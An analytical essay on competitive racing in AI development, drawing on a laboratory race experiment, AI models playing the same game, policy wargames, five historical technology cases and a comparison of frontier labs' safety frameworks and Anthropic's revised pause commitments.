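People may take risks with a £2 prize that they wouldn't take with a company. The head of a frontier lab has far more to lose but also far more to gain, so it isn't clear whether larger stakes would make people play more safely.

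Each player in the experiment had a single rival, which made reacting simple. Players saw every move their rival made and knew the exact chance of a setback. A lab has several competitors, learns about many of their shortcuts late or never, and can only estimate the danger of its own work. Unlike the players, labs can also talk to each other, make promises and answer to regulators.

The most important omission is probably shared risk. A setback in the experiment hurt only the company that had taken the risk, while in Gan's model a catastrophe at one lab wipes out every lab. Shared risk might make people more careful, because a race could ruin everyone, or less careful, because a player who holds back is still exposed to the rival's risks. An experiment with purely private risk can't show which effect is stronger.

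### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the race against copies of themselves. Their team included both original researchers. They first repeated the main regression on the human data and got 0.606 for the effect of the rival's last move, compared with 0.607 in the original analysis. This confirms the calculation but is not a replication with new people.

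Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the AI models, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The AI models also differed in what they reacted to. In a statistical model predicting each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which responded more to its position in the race.

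Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Larger groups had different payoffs and longer prompts, so these figures are a poor test of the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

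These choices depended heavily on what the researchers told the models about themselves. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well AI players understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the larger models, which may well do better.

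For these reasons, the results are better evidence about the models than about the companies that build them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that nobody should base policy on a wargame that uses language models unless there is an auditable case that doing so is safe.

### Crisis games with officials and experts

Simulation games have a more detailed setting than the £2 race, but they make it harder to tell what causes what. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Adler describes the *AI 2027* group's game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, and one player plays the AI, which becomes more capable during the game.

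The outcome of such games can depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In one run of the AI Futures game, a competent and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another run, where the competent and worried government was China's. China had less computing power than the United States and little to offer a rival that didn't share its fears. The other players in that run mostly acted as they expected real labs and governments to act, so the outcome partly reflects what they already believed.

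Of the groups described here, RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run the most games of this kind. By October 2025, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in two-hour sessions, according to Girven, who works on the project. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario that tests how officials might respond to a rival. Participants advise the American president. They first hear from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

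Participants often wanted to speed up American companies by investing in them and relaxing energy regulations. Some also suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. A government can join a race in these ways without requiring or openly asking labs to skip safety tests.

But participants disagreed about how far to go. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

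Beliefs about danger and the value of winning seem to have mattered here, although a taste for gambling had not predicted play in the £2 race. The two results are compatible because someone who dislikes gambles may still race if they think losing would be a disaster.

The RAND games are weaker evidence about how much a rival's move matters. Every run of "Two Moonshots" began with the Chinese programme, so we can't compare the participants' advice with what they would have said without it. They also faced no consequences for their advice, whereas a real official might have to defend it to voters or watch it fail.

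### Reactions as a sign

The race experiment suggests watching what a developer does after a rival takes a shortcut, because a developer on the careful path would have no reason to do the same.

A single reaction is weak evidence, however. Suppose a developer that ignores its rivals would take a given shortcut half the time, and one that reacts to them would take it 65% of the time after a rival had done so, as in the larger estimate from the experiment. If an observer sees the developer follow a rival's shortcut, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Starting from even odds, the probability that the developer ignores its rivals falls only to 43%. An observer needs to see several such occasions and to know how the developer behaves when its rivals hold back.

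That comparison matters because players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it. A lab that tests for longer only because its competitor does may cut its testing when the competitor cuts back.

Developers can also move together without reacting to each other, as copies of Claude Opus 5 did in the AI races. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because both players responded to the risk in the same way, each seemed to follow the other, and the rival's last move carried 43% of the predictive weight. Two labs that drop the same test in the same month may likewise have learned separately that it was useless. To call the second lab's decision a reaction, an observer needs evidence that the lab knew the first had dropped the test and that nothing else had changed its view of the test.

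## Earlier technologies: what showed at the time and what only later

People watching a real industry see far less than players in a laboratory race, and may never learn why a developer hurried or held back. Earlier technologies can help because archives have since opened and investigators have questioned the people involved, so historians can compare what the public saw at the time with what the developers knew.

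The five cases are the wartime atomic bomb, the American fear of Soviet missiles around 1960, the first gene-splicing experiments, the Space Shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each, the questions are what outsiders could see at the time, what came out only later, and whether the developers were being careful or racing.

### A bomb to beat a rival that had given up

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that began largely because scientists feared a German bomb. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how that fear faded. It peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from asking whether a bomb was possible to building one. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence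 about German work. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew, which helped his case for a faster American programme. Around the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. The British could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of work on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final until someone explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. By June, he was speaking of the race in the past tense to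 some of them.

In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, an Allied scientific mission called Alsos captured German documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). According to Wellerstein, however, Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945.

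Groves was right that failing to see a project doesn't prove there is none, but it is still evidence. Suppose Allied intelligence had a 0.8 probability of spotting a serious German bomb programme if there was one. Starting from even odds, finding nothing should lower the probability of such a programme to about 17%. The 0.8 should have risen as the American project grew enormous, because a German one would have been just as hard to hide. Whether a 17% chance justified full speed depends on how bad a German bomb would have been. Groves thought it would be so bad that he wanted no doubt left, and hardly any evidence short of Germany's defeat could have removed all doubt.

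Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany abandoned its own project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist there who left. In *Rotblat Account*, he explained that he had joined because of the German threat and saw no reason to stay after learning that the Germans had given up. Some colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and others because it might save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms to overcome. He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat was writing forty years later, so the exact words are uncertain.

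The public could see none of this. Even Rotblat's colleagues didn't hear his reason, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he keep it secret. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so someone tracking resignations would have seen one man leave for family reasons.

Until about the middle of 1944, the Manhattan Project was on the competitive path, racing a German effort that the Americans had greatly overestimated. After that, the race with Germany can't explain the project's speed, and the war with Japan probably explains most of it. We can therefore test a developer's claim that it is hurrying because of one rival by checking whether it slows down when that rival drops out. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, though a country still at war had other reasons to continue.

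### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. Outsiders had good reason to worry, because the Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. But outsiders could not see how many missiles the Soviets had ready to fire.

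According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap came from comparing the missiles the United States then planned to have with estimates of how many the Soviets would have in future. The estimates were reasonable but wrong. The American plans were fairly firm, while the Soviet forecasts depended on guesses about factories that analysts had never seen. Comparing a lab's current model with what a rival might release next year has a similar problem.

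In one estimate, American analysts projected that the Soviets would have 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. By September 1961, they estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25. The projection for mid-1961 was therefore about 6 to 20 times too high.

Some officials had reason to doubt the projection much sooner. In April 1960, a small group of military and intelligence analysts reported that they could find only one working Soviet launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. One of them briefed Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. In response, officials set up a permanent group to search the rest of the country, which was sensible but took time. Meanwhile, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on closing the gap. The official estimate did not come into line with the small group's finding until September 1961, 17 months after its report.

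An essay from the CIA (1975) attributes the correction to human agents and intercepted communications as well as photographs. Satellite photographs usually get the credit, and Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, stresses the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites because the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union. The revised estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), rested partly on the first positive identification of Soviet missile bases. It still warned of significant gaps in knowledge.

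They also counted 39 launch operations at Tyuratam since January, in the most intensive period of testing so far and the one with the most failures. Foreigners could observe rocket tests, but the tests were a poor guide to the number of missiles in service. Soviet leaders' boasts were no better a guide, because they were easy to make and the government gained by looking strong.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributed the crisis to the impression that the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight had made on everyone, including the estimators. The agency was defending itself, but the argument is plausible, since Sputnik would have alarmed voters whatever the analysts wrote.

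The United States built up its missile force in response to a missile gap that didn't exist, which puts it on the competitive path. It didn't reverse the build-up after the mistake was corrected. It had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviets eventually built a large force of their own.

However, countries sometimes underestimate a rival. Houghton notes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence that the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb almost four years earlier than American experts expected. Anyone who had concluded from the German case that rivals are always further behind than they look would have been badly wrong about the Soviet Union.

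### A pause that everyone kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the group wrote an open letter. It asked scientists everywhere to stop the research the group considered most hazardous until an international conference had assessed the danger. *Science* published the letter that July.

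Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first voluntary one in the history of science and as "universally observed". In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its likely danger. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. These prohibited some experiments and required stronger physical barriers for riskier ones.

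Unlike the other four cases, this one happened mostly in public. Anyone could read the letter, and reporters attended the conference. A biologist would also have found it hard to benefit from cheating, because biologists get credit by publishing and a paper has to describe the method.

Historians have since filled in the commercial background. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg already knew about the plan. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford and the inventors had to defend the application to critics, including some Stanford biochemists. But patenting an existing method did not break the moratorium, so people who expected to make money from a technology could still hold it back for a while.

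This is the closest of the five cases to the careful path, but it was also an easy test. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Everyone stopped together, so a laboratory that complied lost little ground to its rivals, as under the common rule in Gan's model. Any profits were also still remote. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that the techniques had no practical application yet. Many of the laboratories also depended on the same funder, which could later enforce the rules by withdrawing grants.

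The moratorium shows that scientists can stop when no rival gains from the delay. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year while a competitor carried on.

### Challenger and the schedule

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate.

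NASA's haste was partly visible before the Challenger accident. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts that an early plan called for weekly shuttle flights. In 1985, NASA flew only nine missions but still publicly projected 24 a year by 1990. It had scheduled 15 for 1986. Outsiders could see that the plans were ambitious but knew much less about whether NASA had the means to carry them out.

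The strain was obvious inside NASA. Its two flight simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. It had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed to support 12 flights a year, because managers had put off buying them to save money. To get Challenger ready, workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA cited fatigue as a major factor in a serious incident three weeks before the accident, during another shuttle's countdown.

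Shuttle flights also came faster than NASA could learn from them. The agency held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring damage in that shuttle's boosters. The information reached a lower-level review the day before Challenger's launch, too late for the formal preparations.

The commission also investigated rumours that someone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, perhaps so the crew could speak to the president during the State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role denied this under oath, and the commission found no evidence of it. The pressure came from NASA's promises to its customers and its determination to show that the shuttle was an ordinary working vehicle.

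Schedule pressure is only part of the explanation. The Presidential Commission wrote that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the fault in the joint's design, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Thiokol's engineers had discussed the seals for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. The night before the launch, they warned that the cold could stop the seals from working, but their own executives and NASA's project managers rejected a delay. The officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the seals or that the engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything.

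The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the danger became acceptable gradually, not because managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers and managers saw damage to the seals, analysed it, and decided it was within a tolerable range. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage began to look normal, and they judged the next instance against a looser standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

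*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises two further parts of Vaughan's argument. She used "history as cause" to describe how earlier decisions by politicians, engineers and managers combined to produce a disaster. "Structural secrecy" was her term for how an organisation's layers can keep people from learning what they need to know, even if nobody is hiding it. She later wrote most of a chapter of the official report on the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, and found the same pattern there.

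Vaughan warned that schedule pressure and tight budgets persisted at NASA, and that accidents tend to recur in such conditions. She and the commission mostly disagree about how the pressure worked. An honest manager might have refused to consciously trade safety for speed, but if the standard itself had drifted, honest managers could follow all the procedures and still approve the launch.

To tell whether an AI lab's standards are drifting, an observer would need to know which results the lab once considered unacceptable, and whether it relaxed the limit after a model exceeded it. Interviews with sincere staff won't reveal the drift, and neither will a record of completed tests.

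Challenger fits neither path well, because NASA was reckless about speed without being in much of a race. It flew the shuttle more often than it could show was safe. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for some of the same satellite customers, but NASA flew that often mostly because it had promised to.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In the 737 MAX case, the rival moved in December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, which had new engines and which Airbus promised would use up to 15% less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He favoured a completely new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, reportedly told Boeing that his company was about to order hundreds of Airbus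 planes. By August 2011, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them.

Everything except the phone call was public at the time, and the public facts weren't alarming. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Airbus had made the same choice, so one could hardly tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one by that decision alone.

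The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Much of what the public knows about events inside Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

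They found that competition with Airbus had put the programme under great pressure over cost and time. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from repeat tests on the plane's electronics, and it considered cutting thousands more hours of flight-test support and simulator work. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup indicator of airspeed. They were concerned about its cost, and it might have forced airlines to give pilots simulator training, which Boeing had designed the plane to avoid.

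The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, so the plane handled differently in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software acted on a reading from just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, and a false reading set it off in both crashes. Several decisions kept MCAS from getting more attention:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules didn't require it to.
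- In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

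Boeing also had employees whose job was to protect the public by checking designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's staff documented four occasions on the 737 MAX programme when such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, although not all four involved a broken rule. This evidence qualifies Fudenberg and Koh's hopes for embedded evaluators, who need a secure position and a duty to report as well as access.

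Staff of one political party wrote the investigation's final report after the crashes, and knowing the outcome can make ordinary cost-cutting look ominous. They named four themes besides production pressure, including faulty engineering assumptions and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Some mistakes might have happened without competition from Airbus. But the minutes, emails and simulator results date from before the crashes, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

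Of the five, this is the clearest case of a company on the competitive path. Boeing reversed its plan within months of a rival's move, then put its schedule ahead of testing and disclosure. Outsiders could see the reversal, but what made it dangerous stayed inside the company.

Still, the 737 MAX was unusual for its industry. Manufacturers have competed for decades while flying has become much safer. Higgins notes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began, but that the risk of dying on an American airline was almost zero in the five years before the article. Airlines and manufacturers learned many of their safety lessons from crashes. AI developers could learn from small accidents in the same way, but if the first accident were large enough to be irreversible, nobody would be left to apply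 its lessons.

### How far famous cases can be trusted

All five cases are famous, so they aren't a random sample. Challenger and the 737 MAX had thorough inquiries because people died, and investigators looked for pressure and found it. They didn't examine aircraft programmes that also had a countdown clock but produced a safe plane. Without that comparison, nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for the clock. The 39% in Boeing's survey also lacks a comparison. It would be damning if the figure at a safer manufacturer were 5%, but nearly uninformative if it were 35%.

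Famous cases probably also overstate how often the important evidence stays secret, because when an outsider notices a problem early and the company fixes it, no disaster follows and usually nobody writes a book about it. But these cases do show that such evidence can stay secret for years, even in a regulated industry.

Restraint is also easy to miss, because a technology that nobody builds leaves little to investigate. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people often hold back from technologies with apparent value. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and the pause on recombinant DNA. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes every useful technology inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the reward is as large and as near as AI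 companies expect. A technology can also stall because it is expensive or unpopular, so its absence alone doesn't show that anyone was being careful.

Another objection is that AI is too different for any of these cases to help. Governments ran the Manhattan Project, the missile programmes and the shuttle, and universities did most of the early work on recombinant DNA. Boeing is the only case here in which a private company led development. Private ownership makes the record harder to recover, because a company's files don't normally end up in a national archive. Congress obtained Boeing's files only after two crashes. On the other hand, companies can be sued and can lose customers, which were not concerns for General Groves when he ran the Manhattan Project.

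Speed is a more serious difference. Boeing took over five and a half years to get the 737 MAX from announcement to certification, and the House inquiry finished three and a half years after that. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so an inquiry that took as long would describe models that had since been replaced many times. Even in the 17 months it took to revise the missile estimates, a mistaken belief about a rival could shape several generations of AI.

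AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which makes a pause harder to enforce. Once someone has stolen or published a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training, whereas a stolen bomb design still requires factories and nuclear material. But easy copying doesn't rule out restraint. The recombinant DNA moratorium held even though the methods needed only an ordinary laboratory and spread quickly through published papers. Its success probably depended more on having a small community that shared a funder and stopped at the same time than on how hard the methods were to copy.

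Outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, an advantage they lacked in most of these cases. They couldn't test a secret bomb or a Soviet missile. But they still can't see how much testing a lab skipped, or what the lab believed about its rivals when it decided to release the model.

The table compares the five cases, including how long the hidden evidence took to emerge.

| Case | Visible to outsiders at the time | What came out later | How long it took | Path in hindsight |
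|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nothing | Germany was not close to a bomb, and work continued after Allied officials had strong evidence of this | About three years for Goudsmit's account of the evidence, forty for Rotblat's reasons for leaving | Competitive until about mid-1944; after that, other wartime aims kept up the pace |
| Missile gap | Soviet rocket tests, Sputnik and boasts | Few Soviet missiles were ready to fire | 17 months from the first internal doubts to the revised estimate | Competitive, against a rival that was behind |
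| Recombinant DNA | The open letter, the pause, the conference and the guidelines | Patent plans during the pause | Little delay for the pause itself | Careful, at a low cost to those who complied |
| Challenger | An ambitious flight schedule that NASA kept missing | Shortages of parts and training, and a history of damaged seals | Months after the accident, but years after engineers first raised the problem | Not careful, with little sign of a race |
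| Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus's new plane and Boeing's change of plan | Less testing, and facts about MCAS kept from pilots and the FAA | Seven to eight years for the decisions made in 2012 | Competitive |

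## Published safety commitments and the scorecards that grade them

After the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, investigators had to reconstruct the standards that managers had let slip. Frontier labs make part of that work easier by publishing some of their standards in advance, usually in a *safety framework*, a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The strictest frameworks contain a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or release when a model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards.

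Publishing a safety framework is easy, so its existence is weak evidence about which path a lab is on. The framework's wording is better evidence, and so is whether the company changes it once a promise starts to look hard to keep.

### Reading a framework for whether it binds

Whether a framework binds a company depends on what triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides whether a model has reached the trigger, who checks that decision, and what releases the company from its promise. A weakness in one can undo the rest. For example, a promise to halt is worth little if the person who most wants to release the model also decides whether it is dangerous.

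Triggers need especially close reading. A threshold for biological weapons usually compares what someone could do with the model to what they could do without it, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends heavily on the baseline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI measures one of its thresholds against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, so a rival can't move either baseline by releasing a new model. Meta's thresholds depend on how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If Meta means "uniquely" literally, a capability may stop counting toward the threshold once a rival's model offers it too.

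The table applies the five questions to four companies. The Anthropic column describes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in December. The other columns describe the versions of the companies' policies that METR compared in December 2025. Several entries on deciding and checking rely on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

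| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds, including AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack |
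| Required action | Its own planned safeguards; delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Reduce the risk before deploying a High model, and during development of a Critical one | Add safeguards, with conditions for halting | Stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal safety group | Unclear whether anyone but executives can halt a release | Company leaders |
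| Who checks | Outside reviewers, in some circumstances | Outside testers, who cannot enforce the thresholds | No independent audit | No audit of the framework |
| What releases the company | Losing a clear lead, when a rival lacks strong safeguards | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Possibly, other developers not adopting similar rules | Possibly, a rival offering the same capability |

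An unusual provision in Anthropic's policy applies if the company decides to go ahead largely because other labs' models already create the same danger. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must both approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors. Those comparisons are a good place to start looking for rivals' influence on Anthropic's decisions.

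### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set its warning tests early enough to leave a sixfold margin before the real danger level. If a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

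Anthropic's commitments depended little on what its rivals did. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said it would not treat equally dangerous models from other companies as a reason to lower a model's safety level. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

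The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a commitment to pause in its main text. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would stop training equally capable models until its security was strong enough. But a new footnote contained a *competitor clause*, which lets a company relax a safety requirement because of what a rival has done. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower the safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

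Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, had the same clause, again in a footnote. The executive summary covered the safeguards but not the exception.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix, already in version 3.0 (2026), lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research. In the current version, these commitments are as follows.

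| Where rivals stand | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
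| A rival has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make that argument | No required delay |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the other two. It describes a race against a careless competitor, when a pause commitment would be hardest to keep. Anthropic's first commitment ends when the company thinks it has lost its lead, much as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions when a rival gets close. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to pause.

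### Anthropic's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Models had become good enough at biology to pass the quick ones, but a pass didn't prove that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first. Third, no single company could provide some of the protections Anthropic expected to need. It cited a report in which RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

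Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It said it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

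Critics focused on the lost promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as containing a commitment to pause, and call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, made the strongest criticism, saying that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

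Russell's description is too strong for Anthropic, which hasn't announced a plan to release unsafe models. But Anthropic no longer rules out releasing them in the case described in the last row of the table. The commenter is right that the condition changes what the promise is worth, though the promise was never quite unconditional, given the 2023 emergency exception and the 2024 footnote.

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful lab that stops alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But in Gan's model, where every lab puts the same effort into safety, a slowdown by one lab still made catastrophe less likely. A lone pause would backfire only if the other labs were considerably more careless than the one that stopped, or sped up in response. Both are possible, but Anthropic gave no estimate of the danger.

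Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what it expected others to do, which is how race dynamics work. That doesn't make the company insincere. A conditional promise that a company intends to keep is more useful to an observer than an unconditional one it would drop under pressure.

### A threshold reached

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus to disclose that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic based its disclosure on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day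 earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports the model's tests and risks), it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold.

The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, although it measured progress differently. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to have, at a minimum, security good enough to stop states from stealing the model. Under the current policy, that level of security is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan at this stage is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, improve its search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and report on all of this with outside review. The rewrite therefore came less than nine months before the old security requirement would probably have become very expensive to meet.

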